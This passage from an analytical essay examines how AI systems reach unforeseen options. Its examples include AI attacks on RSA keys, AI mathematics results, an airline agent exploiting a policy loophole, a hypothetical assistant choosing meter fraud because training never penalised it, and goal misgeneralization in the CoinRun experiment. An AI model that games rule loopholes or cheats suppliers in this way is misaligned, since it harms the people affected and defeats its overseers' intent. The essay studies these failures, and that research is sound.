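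In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had found two ways to attack RSA, an older encryption and signature system, using fewer resources. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one helps attackers forge signatures and the other helps them factor keys. Both apply to outdated 1024-bit keys, while keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Attackers were already known to want to do these things, so only the more efficient methods were new. The agents worked with human cryptographers who could follow the ideas as they developed, so there was no clear moment when people first had to make sense of a finished option.

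The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI described in December matter most, because they concern some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies made them separately while testing unreleased models. The newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected, and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes US agencies as saying that there is no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies still moved up the replacement of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Attackers can prepare for such an option before they have it. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock later.

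Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the researchers needed to understand them. The researchers evidently understood enough to say which standards are safe and what people should do.

All of these findings look like options nobody had thought of, and they surprised the open research community. Intelligence agencies don't publish what they know, so it is harder to establish whether the findings surprised everyone. IBM's cipher designers knew of one major method of attack by 1974, but academic researchers didn't publish it until around 1990.

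### No clear case of an incomprehensible option

These cases reach the second grade, but none clearly reaches the third. People could judge each option once they saw it, though only insiders can tell whether that is true of the December findings. This is somewhat reassuring, because people can forbid or plan around an option they understand.

But the cases come from areas where incomprehensible options are least likely to show up. A Go game has a winner, and an attack either recovers the key or fails, so people can confirm that an option works even if they don't follow the reasoning. No comparable test shows who will bear the risk over many years under the web of several thousand energy contracts.

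Options that nobody can understand are also unlikely to be documented. A company that receives a proposal nobody can assess will probably reject it or treat it as a model error. Readers may be unable to distinguish a good plan beyond human judgement from a bad plan in confusing language. The lack of documented cases is therefore stronger evidence about games and cryptography than about finance or politics.

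### Estimating how often a system surprises people

Anecdotes show that capable systems sometimes reach options nobody had thought of, but anyone judging a system needs to know how often it will do so in a particular job. The first step is to list the options people can foresee, before looking at what the system does.

Cao's audit is a useful model. It went through each clause of the airline policy, and of a similar policy for a shop, with four questions in mind:

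- Does the clause cover the situation?
- Does it deal with borderline cases?
- Does it combine clearly with the other clauses?
- Does it rely on unstated assumptions?

This turned up 17 loopholes before Cao had examined a single run. Cao then looked at 1,968 runs by three models. Five of the loopholes affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks, and none affected the 114 shop tasks, where the software rejected the forbidden steps. (With only two policies to compare, Cao can't separate the effect of the software from that of the shop's simpler rules.)

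Cao's method for counting unclear rules can also be used to count new ideas. For the home assistant, several people would list every way they can think of to cut the heating bill, honest or not. The assistant would then make plans for a random sample of households, without carrying any of them out. For each plan missing from the list, reviewers would ask landlords and engineers whether they knew of it, and record how long it took to understand. The answers would separate options that were only unlabelled from those that may be unconceived. The time taken would show whether any are close to incomprehensible.

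If none of n independent cases contains an unlisted plan, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 cases with no unlisted plans, that upper limit is 1%, so a company whose assistants make 10,000 plans a day could still face 100 unlisted plans daily. If 7 cases in 50 contained an unlisted plan, the estimated rate would be 14%, with a plausible range from about 7% to 26%.

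During their wartime codebreaking, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a formula that estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the assistant has produced 500 plans, and 12 kinds of plan have appeared only once, the chance that the next plan will be of a new kind is about 12/500, or 2.4%. The estimate doesn't require anyone to be able to describe the new kind in advance.

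Judges should also run each task several times. In one of the airline tasks, two of the three models tried the upgrade trick in only one run out of four. If a plan appears in a quarter of runs, the chance of never seeing it is 75% with one run, 32% with four, and about 6% with ten.

Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by *Bayesian surprise*, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. In the simplest case, if the observer gave an outcome probability p and it then happened, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, so the move carried 13.3 bits of surprise for anyone who shared that estimate and expected AlphaGo to play like a human. Nobody can assign a probability to a specific option they haven't thought of, but a judge with a list of known options can assign one to "anything not on the list".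 If the judge writes down 5% and unlisted plans appear in 20% of cases, the list was less complete than the judge believed.

All these estimates assume that future cases resemble the sample. A new model or tool breaks that assumption, as with Arbital's second barrel, so the judge has to repeat the exercise after every upgrade.

### Hindsight and selective reporting

Once people have seen a solution, they tend to think it was obvious. In the headline of *What AI mostly brings is persistence*, an article about AI and old encryption puzzles, TechRadar asks whether it is suspicious that "such an obvious thing" went undiscovered for 25 years. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know how a historical episode ended rate that ending as more likely than people who don't. Reviewers with the same bias will dismiss real surprises as things they would have thought of,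 so they will underestimate how often systems reach options nobody had thought of.

A list of options written in advance makes it harder to call a plan obvious in hindsight, since the plan is either on the list or not. Judges can also mix the system's plan with equally strange plans that don't work, and ask experts to pick the one that works before they hear the result. If the experts do no better than chance, the plan was not obvious. People also make the opposite error, calling something unforeseeable when they overlooked it. The airline case looked more novel in the product announcement than it did after Cao's audit.

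Selective reporting also distorts the rate in both directions. Companies publicise impressive finds and have little reason to describe the thousands of runs that produced ordinary plans, so readers don't know how many runs it took to produce the surprises. But the most dangerous finds may stay secret, as with the methods behind the December statement, and rumours spread when information is missing. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of speculation in November, including false claims that AI had broken RSA. Anthropic then published four papers on a different kind of cryptography. One described an attack that would require a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three supported the security of the systems in question.

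A fixed set of tasks can supply the missing total if the developer commits, before the runs begin, to publishing every result. Willison mentions one candidate, CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with three universities as part of the July work. It covers only attacks on cryptography, where success is fairly easy to define. For an assistant that manages money or negotiates contracts, someone would first have to decide what counts as a good plan.

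## Deciding whether an option is new or a recombination of familiar ones

A *recombination* is an option that puts known elements together in a way not seen before. It can surprise everyone even though all its parts are familiar. People who trust training by example often argue that nearly every new option is a recombination, so a system that has learned how to treat the elements has already learned much about how to treat any option it may find. The two claims need separate checks, because lessons about the parts may well not carry over to the whole, even if every new option is made of old parts.

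### Invention as recombination

In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), the economist Joseph Schumpeter described development as carrying out "new combinations" of materials and forces that people already have. He remarked that adding mail coaches, however many, will never produce a railway. The railway combined the steam engine, already used to pump water out of mines, with rails, already used for horse-drawn coal wagons.

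Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, turned the idea into a model of economic growth and compared research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties. In the simplest version, researchers cross every pair of ideas that nobody has tried, and a fixed share π of the crosses works. With A ideas there are C(A) = A(A − 1)/2 pairs, and the untried pairs are those that include at least one idea from the latest round. So:

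new ideas next round = π × [C(A now) − C(A one round ago)]

Suppose there are 200 ideas, 10 of them from the latest round, and 1% of crosses work. The next four rounds produce about 19, 41, 97 and 300 new ideas, and growth eventually outpaces any exponential curve. Real economies don't behave like this, because it takes work to find out whether a cross works. In the full model, the chance of success depends on how much effort researchers spend on each cross, and untried pairs soon pile up faster than researchers can examine them. Weitzman concludes that ideas are plentiful and that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden similarly expected that generating ideas would be easier for computers than evaluating them. An AI system that tests crosses with little effort loosens Weitzman's limit for inventions,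 but someone still has to judge whether people should use those inventions.

The best figures come from patents. The US Patent Office describes what is new in each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) analysed the codes of all patents granted between 1790 and 2010 and found that 77% have at least two. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, compared with about 12% now. New codes appeared much more slowly after about 1870, but new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate. About 60% of new patents have a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and 40% reuse an existing one. Many combinations remain untried, since 161,000 codes form about 13 billion pairs.

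These figures support the recombination view less strongly than they seem to. When examiners introduce a code, they also apply it to older patents that fit it, so a capability can look older in the records than it did at the time. The 40% of patents that reuse a combination still had to be new and non-obvious to qualify, so the codes don't capture whatever was new about them.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers a finer classification. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise:

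- **Combinational creativity** links familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- **Exploratory creativity** follows the rules of an accepted style or theory to places nobody has visited, as most working scientists and artists do.
- **Transformational creativity** changes or drops one of those rules. Chemists had assumed that the carbon atoms in organic molecules form strings. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that in benzene they form a ring, which opened up a whole branch of chemistry.

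Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. An unconceived option must be new in history, but an unlabelled one may be new only to the system.

A determined defender of the recombination view can describe almost any invention as a recombination, but the description becomes less informative the more it covers. Transformation seems the hardest case for this view, since an idea that breaks the old rules isn't just a rearrangement of what they allowed. But Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. Some researchers go further and treat transformation as exploration at a higher level, a search through possible rules. Rings were also a familiar idea in Kekulé's day, so even his idea can be described as a recombination.

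In 2009, Boden thought combination would be the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for computers. Programs could easily produce new pairs of ideas, but they lacked the extensive world knowledge needed to pick out the interesting ones. Pretraining now gives language models much of that knowledge.

### AI mathematics as a test

Mathematics is the best-documented field for testing the recombination view, because a proof sets out its steps and experts can trace where each method came from. It also has many recent cases. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

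djbinder found no support for the deflationary explanation that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single objects that refute a general claim and that a fast search through known constructions might turn up. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share for the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October (roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems its model had attempted), of which 78, or 21%, are counterexamples. We can't tell from these shares whether the proofs recombine old methods, though, because both counterexamples and general proofs can be found with or without a new idea.

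That requires looking at individual proofs. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, with an exponent that falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts believed him. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing point sets with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is fixed and greater than zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and got an ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as n grows, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

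Most of the proof's ingredients were old. The square grid comes from the whole numbers extended by the square root of −1, and the proof replaces that system with much larger ones of the same family, called number fields. It requires an infinite sequence of ever larger fields that stay well behaved. The mathematicians Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to get one in the 1960s, and coding theorists had long used such fields. Each field must also contain many numbers of size exactly 1. These come from a pigeonhole argument (if there are more objects than boxes, two objects must share a box) that resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

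Alon and colleagues also identify a new ingredient. Earlier mathematicians had counted numbers of size 1 inside a fixed field, where the count grows too slowly to beat the grid. The AI proof lets the field grow without limit. In Boden's terms, this could be a combination, since mathematicians had already used growing sequences of fields in related problems, or a small transformation, since it drops a restriction that earlier counts had kept. The nine mathematicians credit the crucial ideas to their predecessors "at least in retrospect". That qualification is fair because, although the parts had been available for decades, people who believed the conjecture had little reason to put them together.

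The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is a harder case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and cites a remark by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

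In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs, two by AI and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof spanned the most fields, 12, and had the largest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new type of mathematics.

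The map can't confirm that the proof is a recombination, although it looks like strong evidence for one. Zador, who is not a mathematician, had a program assign every step to one of 35 existing fields, so a new kind of mathematics would have been placed in one of them too. Patent codes share this weakness to some extent, since examiners describe most inventions in the vocabulary they already have. Mathematicians also have yet to work out what the 17 million lines contain. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points out that Alpöge guided the work over several months, so some of the decisions about what to combine were probably human.

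Experts' reactions to the October results are consistent with this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that he found his favourite trick, which replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considers about as far apart as possible. He calls both solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to understand. The two assessments are compatible because applying a known trick where nobody expected it to work is itself a new idea.

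Recombination describes much of the best recent AI mathematics reasonably well, but the results weren't foreseeable, even to people who knew all the parts. So an option can combine familiar parts and still be one nobody had thought of.

### How many combinations a million labels cover

Suppose a system can take 1,000 familiar actions, such as sending an email or moving money between accounts, and people have labelled each one. With 1,000 choices at each step, there are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ possible five-step plans. If developers label a million of these plans, they cover one in a billion.

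Training could still succeed despite this ratio, because a rule can cover cases that nobody labelled, as it does for the child who has practised small sums. Whether it succeeds depends on how complicated the right rule is. If the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its steps, then 1,000 numbers determine all 10¹⁵ verdicts, and a million labels are more than enough.

Problems arise when actions change one another's effects. The table doesn't account for the order or repetition of actions, and it applies only if developers draw the million labelled plans at random.

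| Number of actions that interact | Possible groups of that size | Average number of labelled plans containing a given group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 20 |
| 3 | about 166 million | 0.06 |
| 4 | about 41 billion | 0.0001 |
| 5 | about 8 trillion | 0.0000001 |

If two actions are harmless separately but dangerous together, about 20 labelled plans will contain both, so the system will have examples to learn from. A dangerous trio of actions has only about a 6% chance of appearing in even one plan. These figures are for plans chosen at random. In practice, developers look for dangerous combinations, which helps with the trios they think of.

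New tools add to the problem quickly. The growth model in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) starts from the fact that one more ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. A judge should likewise treat one new permission for an assistant as doubling the number of possible combinations.

### When the parts are acceptable and the whole is not

Photographing a street, recognising a face and keeping records are all familiar acts, and most people accept each of them in most settings. A system that does all three across a city can reconstruct where everyone goes, whom they meet and which doctor they visit. The objection is to the combination, because the system could not track people this way without all three. Even correct labels for the separate acts therefore don't establish whether the combination is acceptable.

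The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar combination in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, containing 12,898 points, without a search warrant. Earlier rulings suggested that people have little claim to privacy in their movements on public roads or in records they have handed over to a company. The Court nevertheless held, by five votes to four, that police generally need a warrant for such a detailed history. All nine justices knew the precedents about the parts, but those precedents did not settle how to judge the combination.

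Sometimes scale makes an option new without any new combination of steps. In the heating example, warming the rooms before the daily price peak saves money and bothers nobody, so an assistant's developers would have labelled the plan good. If a million assistants carry it out at the same moment, they create a new peak an hour earlier, which may overload the power grid.

### The reply that reasons combine too

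Defenders of training by example can reasonably reply that people judge a plan by asking general questions, such as whether it hurts anyone, whether those affected have agreed to it, and whether it deceives anybody, rather than by looking up a verdict for each step. A system that has learned these reasons can ask the same questions about a plan it has never seen. It can object to city-wide tracking because the people tracked haven't agreed to it and because it gives whoever runs it power over everyone else, even if nobody has labelled its three parts together in advance.

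Describing plans by the reasons that apply to them can turn an impossible labelling job into a large but feasible one. Suppose 20 reasons decide most cases, and each one either applies or doesn't. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so a million well-chosen labels could cover nearly all of them.

Reasons do interact, so a system can't just add them up. A surgeon's cut harms the patient, but with the patient's valid consent, it doesn't wrong them at all. If the surgeon got that consent by lying about the operation, the consent doesn't count, and the cut is a wrong again. The philosopher Shelly Kagan coined the term "additive fallacy" for the assumption that a factor makes the same difference wherever it appears. But 20 reasons form only 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, few enough for a system to learn from examples how they interact.

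This is the best case for learning from examples, and it depends on two abilities. The system has to predict what the whole plan will do, because it can't take a loss of privacy into account if it hasn't noticed it. More capable systems should be better at this. The system also has to recognise whether a reason applies to an unfamiliar case, and greater capability may not be enough for that.

### No vehicles in the park

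The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard illustration in 1958. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain fringe around it, which he later called their *open texture*. Fellow legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with a harder case, in which some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out.

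Fuller's truck example gives the defenders some support. Someone who understands why the rule exists (to protect peace, quiet and the safety of pedestrians) can see that a truck used as a memorial threatens none of these. A system that has learned the reasons behind its examples could judge a new option the same way, and would do better than one that had learned only which objects count as vehicles.

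The toy car in *The Concept of Law* (1961) is a less encouraging case. Hart imagines that it has an electric motor and that nobody thought of one when writing the rule. Children would enjoy the car, but it would disturb people who came for the quiet. Knowing that the rule protects quiet doesn't help much, because its makers never decided how much quiet to give up for children's fun. Hart says people settle such a case by choosing between the competing interests, which makes their original aim more definite.

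If Hart is right, training examples can't cover some new options, however capable the learner, because there is no correct answer to convey until people choose one. The airline loophole looks like such a case. Each step was permitted, the customer wanted the change, and the agent lied to nobody, so the dispute was about how much weight to give the purpose of a rule. A model trained on the conflicting answer keys that Cao found would have learned only that its graders disagreed.

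"Consent" also has borderline cases. It is unclear whether people consent to face recognition by walking past a sign that announces it, or whether someone who has to use a city's only railway station can really refuse. A system may give weight to consent and still have no settled way to apply the word. Because of such cases, the reply about reasons holds only for options where informed people would agree on which reasons apply and how much they weigh.

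### Experiments on new combinations

Researchers use the term *compositional generalisation* for success on new combinations of familiar components. In a well-known early test, published in 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained small neural networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data included "jump" only on its own but had other verbs in many combinations. The best network then got only about 1% of new commands such as "jump twice" right. The same networks got about 90% right when the withheld combinations involved "turn left", largely because the training data included that action within other commands, such as "walk left".

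More recent results are mixed. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gave open language models examples of simple tasks in their prompts, then tested them on tasks that required several of those skills together. The models typically showed limited ability, and had trouble recognising that the new task was a combination and picking out the examples that taught the relevant skills. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that models which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements can also struggle to combine skills they have already learned. To help with this, it looks for the component skills inside existing demonstrations and uses them as extra guidance in training.

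Training on combinations helps, within limits. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used rewards to train models on composed tasks about search trees (branching structures that keep items in order) and graphs (networks of linked points). The gains held up when the test trees were more lopsided, or when the graphs used a different threshold for linking points. The gains were only modest when a test also required a skill missing from training, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinical appointments into a tree problem. This suggests treating an option that rearranges practised parts differently from one that includes a part the system has never practised.

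*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) has the cleanest design, though it studied image-generating models. The researchers arranged every combination of two properties, such as colour and shape, in a grid. They trained models on a fraction of the cells and tested them on the rest. Training on more distinct combinations helped more than adding samples of the same ones. When training covered 75% of the colour and shape grid, the models got both properties right on every missing combination.

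A million labelled five-step plans, by contrast, cover 0.0000001% of the possibilities. The comparison is a little unfair, because larger grids may need a much smaller share, and language models write good sentences whose exact wording never occurred in training. But it suggests that developers should choose varied examples to label. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) takes that approach for language models. It treats each task as a set of skills, arranges the skills in a tree of related groups, and generates training data that joins skills from different but related groups. A developer could combine reasons in the same way, for example by writing more cases in which deception undermines consent.

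These experiments are of limited use to a judge for two reasons. First, they mostly use small or open models in simple settings. In the October mathematics, the strongest models joined methods from distant fields, so the experiments' findings about failure may already be out of date for frontier models. Second, they test whether a model can carry out a combination, but not whether it should. A proof checker rejects every mathematical combination that doesn't work, but no equivalent checker exists for conduct. A model could therefore become excellent at combining skills while remaining mediocre at combining lessons about when to use them. Measuring that gap requires separate tests of moral judgement.

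### Sorting a given option

Since almost any option counts as a recombination under some description, a yes-or-no answer won't help a judge much. These questions are more useful:

1. Which steps does the option consist of, and which of them do the labelled examples cover?
2. Does it drop a restriction that every training case respected, such as one household at a time, or a meter that works properly?
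3. Does the objection disappear if you remove one step or reduce the scale? If so, labels on the individual steps can't settle the case.
4. Which reasons decide the case, and would informed people agree that they apply?
5. If the reasons conflict, do the labelled examples include a case with the same conflict?

It helps to describe an option by both its steps and its effects before deciding whether it is new. The steps, "open and close the valves in a certain rhythm", sound like ordinary radiator control, but the effect, "make the meter record too little", makes the problem obvious.

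| Option | Restriction dropped | Deciding reasons | Help from existing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat one home before the price peak | None | Cost and comfort | Good: lessons about tariffs carry over |
| Do the same in a million homes at once | One household at a time | Strain on a shared grid | Poor, unless some examples involve crowding |
| Work the valves so that the meter records too little | The meter reading matches the heat used | Honesty towards the supplier | Good, if the assistant learned honesty about bills in general |
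| Track everyone in a city | Identifying particular people for a particular purpose | Consent, privacy, safety and power | Partial: people disagree about some of the trade-offs |
| Sign several thousand linked energy contracts | A person can follow the terms | Unknown, because nobody can predict the effects | Very little until someone can |

All five options consist mostly of familiar steps, but they need very different treatment. The meter trick is the most technically unusual, but a simple lesson about honesty would cover it. Heating a million homes early requires no new engineering, but an assistant that has learned only about one household could easily get it wrong.

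## Working out what the training examples settle about an unlabelled option

An assistant can apply a lesson about honest bills to the meter trick only if it could have learned that lesson in training. If the meter worked in every training case, the examples can't show how much a false reading matters. A small model that describes each option with three numbers makes the problem precise.

### A feature that never varies

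Suppose people score some options, and the assistant learns to reproduce their scores with a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × saving + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × missed heat

Saving is in euros a month. Discomfort, in points, covers cold and hassle. Missed heat is the percentage of the household's heat that the meter does not record, and it is 0 in every training case. The last two columns of this invented table show the scores under two sets of weights, A = (1, −1, 0) and B = (1, −1, −3).

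| Option | Saving | Discomfort | Missed heat | People's score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the temperature at night | 12 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Switch to a cheaper tariff | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Turn the heating off with a frail grandparent at home | 60 | 140 | 0 | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| Heat the rooms before the price peak | 30 | 3 | 0 | none | 27 | 27 |
| Work the valves so that the meter records too little | 45 | 0 | 35 | none | 45 | −60 |

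Both sets of weights reproduce every human score exactly, but the meter trick scores 18 points above the price-peak plan under A and 87 points below it under B. The examples fix w₁ at 1 and w₂ at −1 but do not constrain w₃. The trick scores higher than the plan whenever w₃ is above about −0.51.

Even a million more cases with a working meter would not determine w₃, but a single case with a faulty reading would. Suppose a tenant holds a magnet against the meter, which then misses 10% of the heat and saves the tenant 10 euros, and people score this at −20. Then 10 + 10w₃ = −20, so w₃ = −3. Magnets are an old form of meter fraud, so developers could easily include this case. They can teach the right response to a trick nobody has thought of only if they foresee the feature that makes it wrong.

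The price-peak plan has no label either, but the examples settle its score. Its features are one and a half times those of the tariff switch, so any weights that fit the examples give it 27. In a linear model like this one, the examples settle a new option's score whenever you can build its features by scaling and adding the features of training cases.

Training examples also leave individual weights undetermined when two features always vary together. If every training option that cheated the supplier also upset the family, the examples would determine only the sum of the two weights. The assistant might then have learned to avoid upsetting the family without learning anything about cheating suppliers.

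A real network has no column labelled "missed heat", so a judge can't simply look for zeros. The judge can still ask whether the new option changes anything that stayed the same throughout training. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop that held only mugs and ingredients. If someone later leaves a vase there, the training data don't settle whether breaking it is good, bad or neutral.

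### The standard guarantee and where it stops

Learning theory has a well-known result about using a system on cases unlike its training cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a learner that must give a yes-or-no answer, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used by someone else. For every rule h that the learner could choose,

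error of h in use ≤ error of h on training cases + d/2 + λ

The distance d measures how different the training cases are from the cases met in use, as far as this learner's rules can detect. Any two rules the learner could choose disagree at some rate in training and at some rate in use, and d is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error, in training plus in use, that any single rule achieves. If λ is large, no rule does well in both places, and good results in training are no reason to expect good results in use.

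In use, h can go wrong only where it disagrees with the best joint rule or where that rule is itself wrong. The two rules disagree in use at most d/2 more often than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding up these rates gives the bound. With a training error of 2%, a d/2 of 5% and a λ of 1%, the error in use is at most 8%.

If the assistant approves any option with a positive score, weights A and B agree on every training case but always disagree on the meter trick. If every case in use were a trick of this kind, d/2 would be 100%, and the bound would allow the assistant to be wrong every time. If tricks made up 5% of the cases, the bound could be only 8%, but that would still allow the assistant to get every trick wrong.

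The bound takes the mix of cases as given, but when an assistant looks for the option with the highest score, its learned rule helps determine that mix. With weights A, it will choose the meter trick wherever the trick is available, even if it's only one option among hundreds.

Developers can estimate d without labels, roughly by training a classifier to tell the two sets of cases apart. The more easily the classifier separates them, the larger the distance. But this requires a sample of the cases in use, and developers can't sample options that nobody has thought of. Estimating λ requires both that sample and labels for it.

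An upper limit of 100% doesn't prove that the error will be high, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that without further assumptions no learner can reliably keep it low. In one construction, the training cases are the odd-numbered points on a line and the cases in use are the even-numbered ones. Two possible worlds have the same labels at every odd point and opposite labels at every even point. A learner sees the same training data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its error rates on the even points therefore add up to 100%, and in at least one world it is wrong half the time or more.

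It doesn't help to assume that the correct label for each point stays the same between training and use, because no point occurs in both. For the same reason, it helps little that meter fraud was always wrong. The proof covers the worst case, though, and Ben-David, Luu and their co-authors remark that people, animals and machines clearly do carry lessons from one setting to another. These learners must be relying on something besides the labels.

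### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the underlying problem in the 1940s and 1950s using an invented word, *grue*. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements imply different colours for an emerald first examined after t.

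Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the language we start with. We need a date to define "grue", which makes it seem contrived, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if observed before t and green otherwise) would need a date to define "green". In his view, we expect emeralds to stay green because "green" has a long record of use in successful predictions, which is a fact about our habits that we can't learn from the emeralds alone.

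A grue-like rule for the assistant would be "be honest about meters when the method was known before 2027, and otherwise save as much as possible". It fits every training example, including the magnet. Few people would expect training to produce it, because the assistant would have to learn an exception that no example rewarded.

Weights A are a more realistic worry. They contain no strange exception, only a missing term, which makes them simpler than B. A learner biased toward simple rules will probably avoid the grue-like rule, but the same bias leads it to A rather than B.

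### What fills the gap

The data leave w₃ open, so its value depends on other things, including the learning method. The usual method changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the examples never move w₃ from its starting value while missed heat is always 0. If developers start it at 0, or add the common penalty on large weights, the assistant ends up indifferent to false readings. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case. When two settings of a network both do well in training but behave differently afterwards, which one developers get depends on inductive bias and on chance, including the random starting values.

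Pretraining gives a language model a better starting point because the text includes rigged meters, court cases and angry neighbours, and the missing feature varies a great deal across it. The language model can probably predict that people would condemn the valve trick, but it may not act on that prediction. Unlike in the linear model, later training on other subjects can also change how much weight a real network gives to false readings.

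Developers can also state a principle, such as "do not cheat suppliers". This makes w₃ negative, but not necessarily by enough to rank the trick below the price-peak plan. At w₃ = −0.3, the trick scores 34.5 and still ranks higher. A flat prohibition excludes the trick whatever its score, as long as the assistant recognises it as cheating.

In the cheese experiment, explanatory documents decided between two values that fitted the same examples. An instruction was less effective in an older test by Shah and colleagues. They gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked a user for two unknown values and then calculated a result. The prompt also told it to give the result once it knew all the values. When an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked questions like "What's 6?" It followed the pattern in the examples even though the instruction covered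 this case. Gopher is far weaker than current models, so the test is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it happens now.

Underdetermination therefore proves that a bad extension of the examples exists, but not that training will produce it. Goodman's riddle applies equally to people, who still agree that emeralds are green. Which extensions training tends to favour is a separate dispute, largely about motives. In some experiments, though, training has clearly produced a bad one.

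### CoinRun and what followed

The best-known example is the CoinRun experiment, in which the agent ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent from scratch on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that this reward was exactly right. But in every training level the agent reached either both the coin and the right-hand end or neither, so the data couldn't show which of the two was being rewarded.

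Langosco and colleagues then tested what the agent had learned instead. When they made the end wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times. A second part of the system, which estimates future reward, rated positions just before the wall highest, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its ratings. The two parts had therefore generalized differently from the same examples, and neither had done so as intended.

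In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training didn't indicate whether colour or shape mattered, so this choice was a mistake only if the designers had intended the agent to go by shape.

A few examples that separate the candidate goals can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably in the test.

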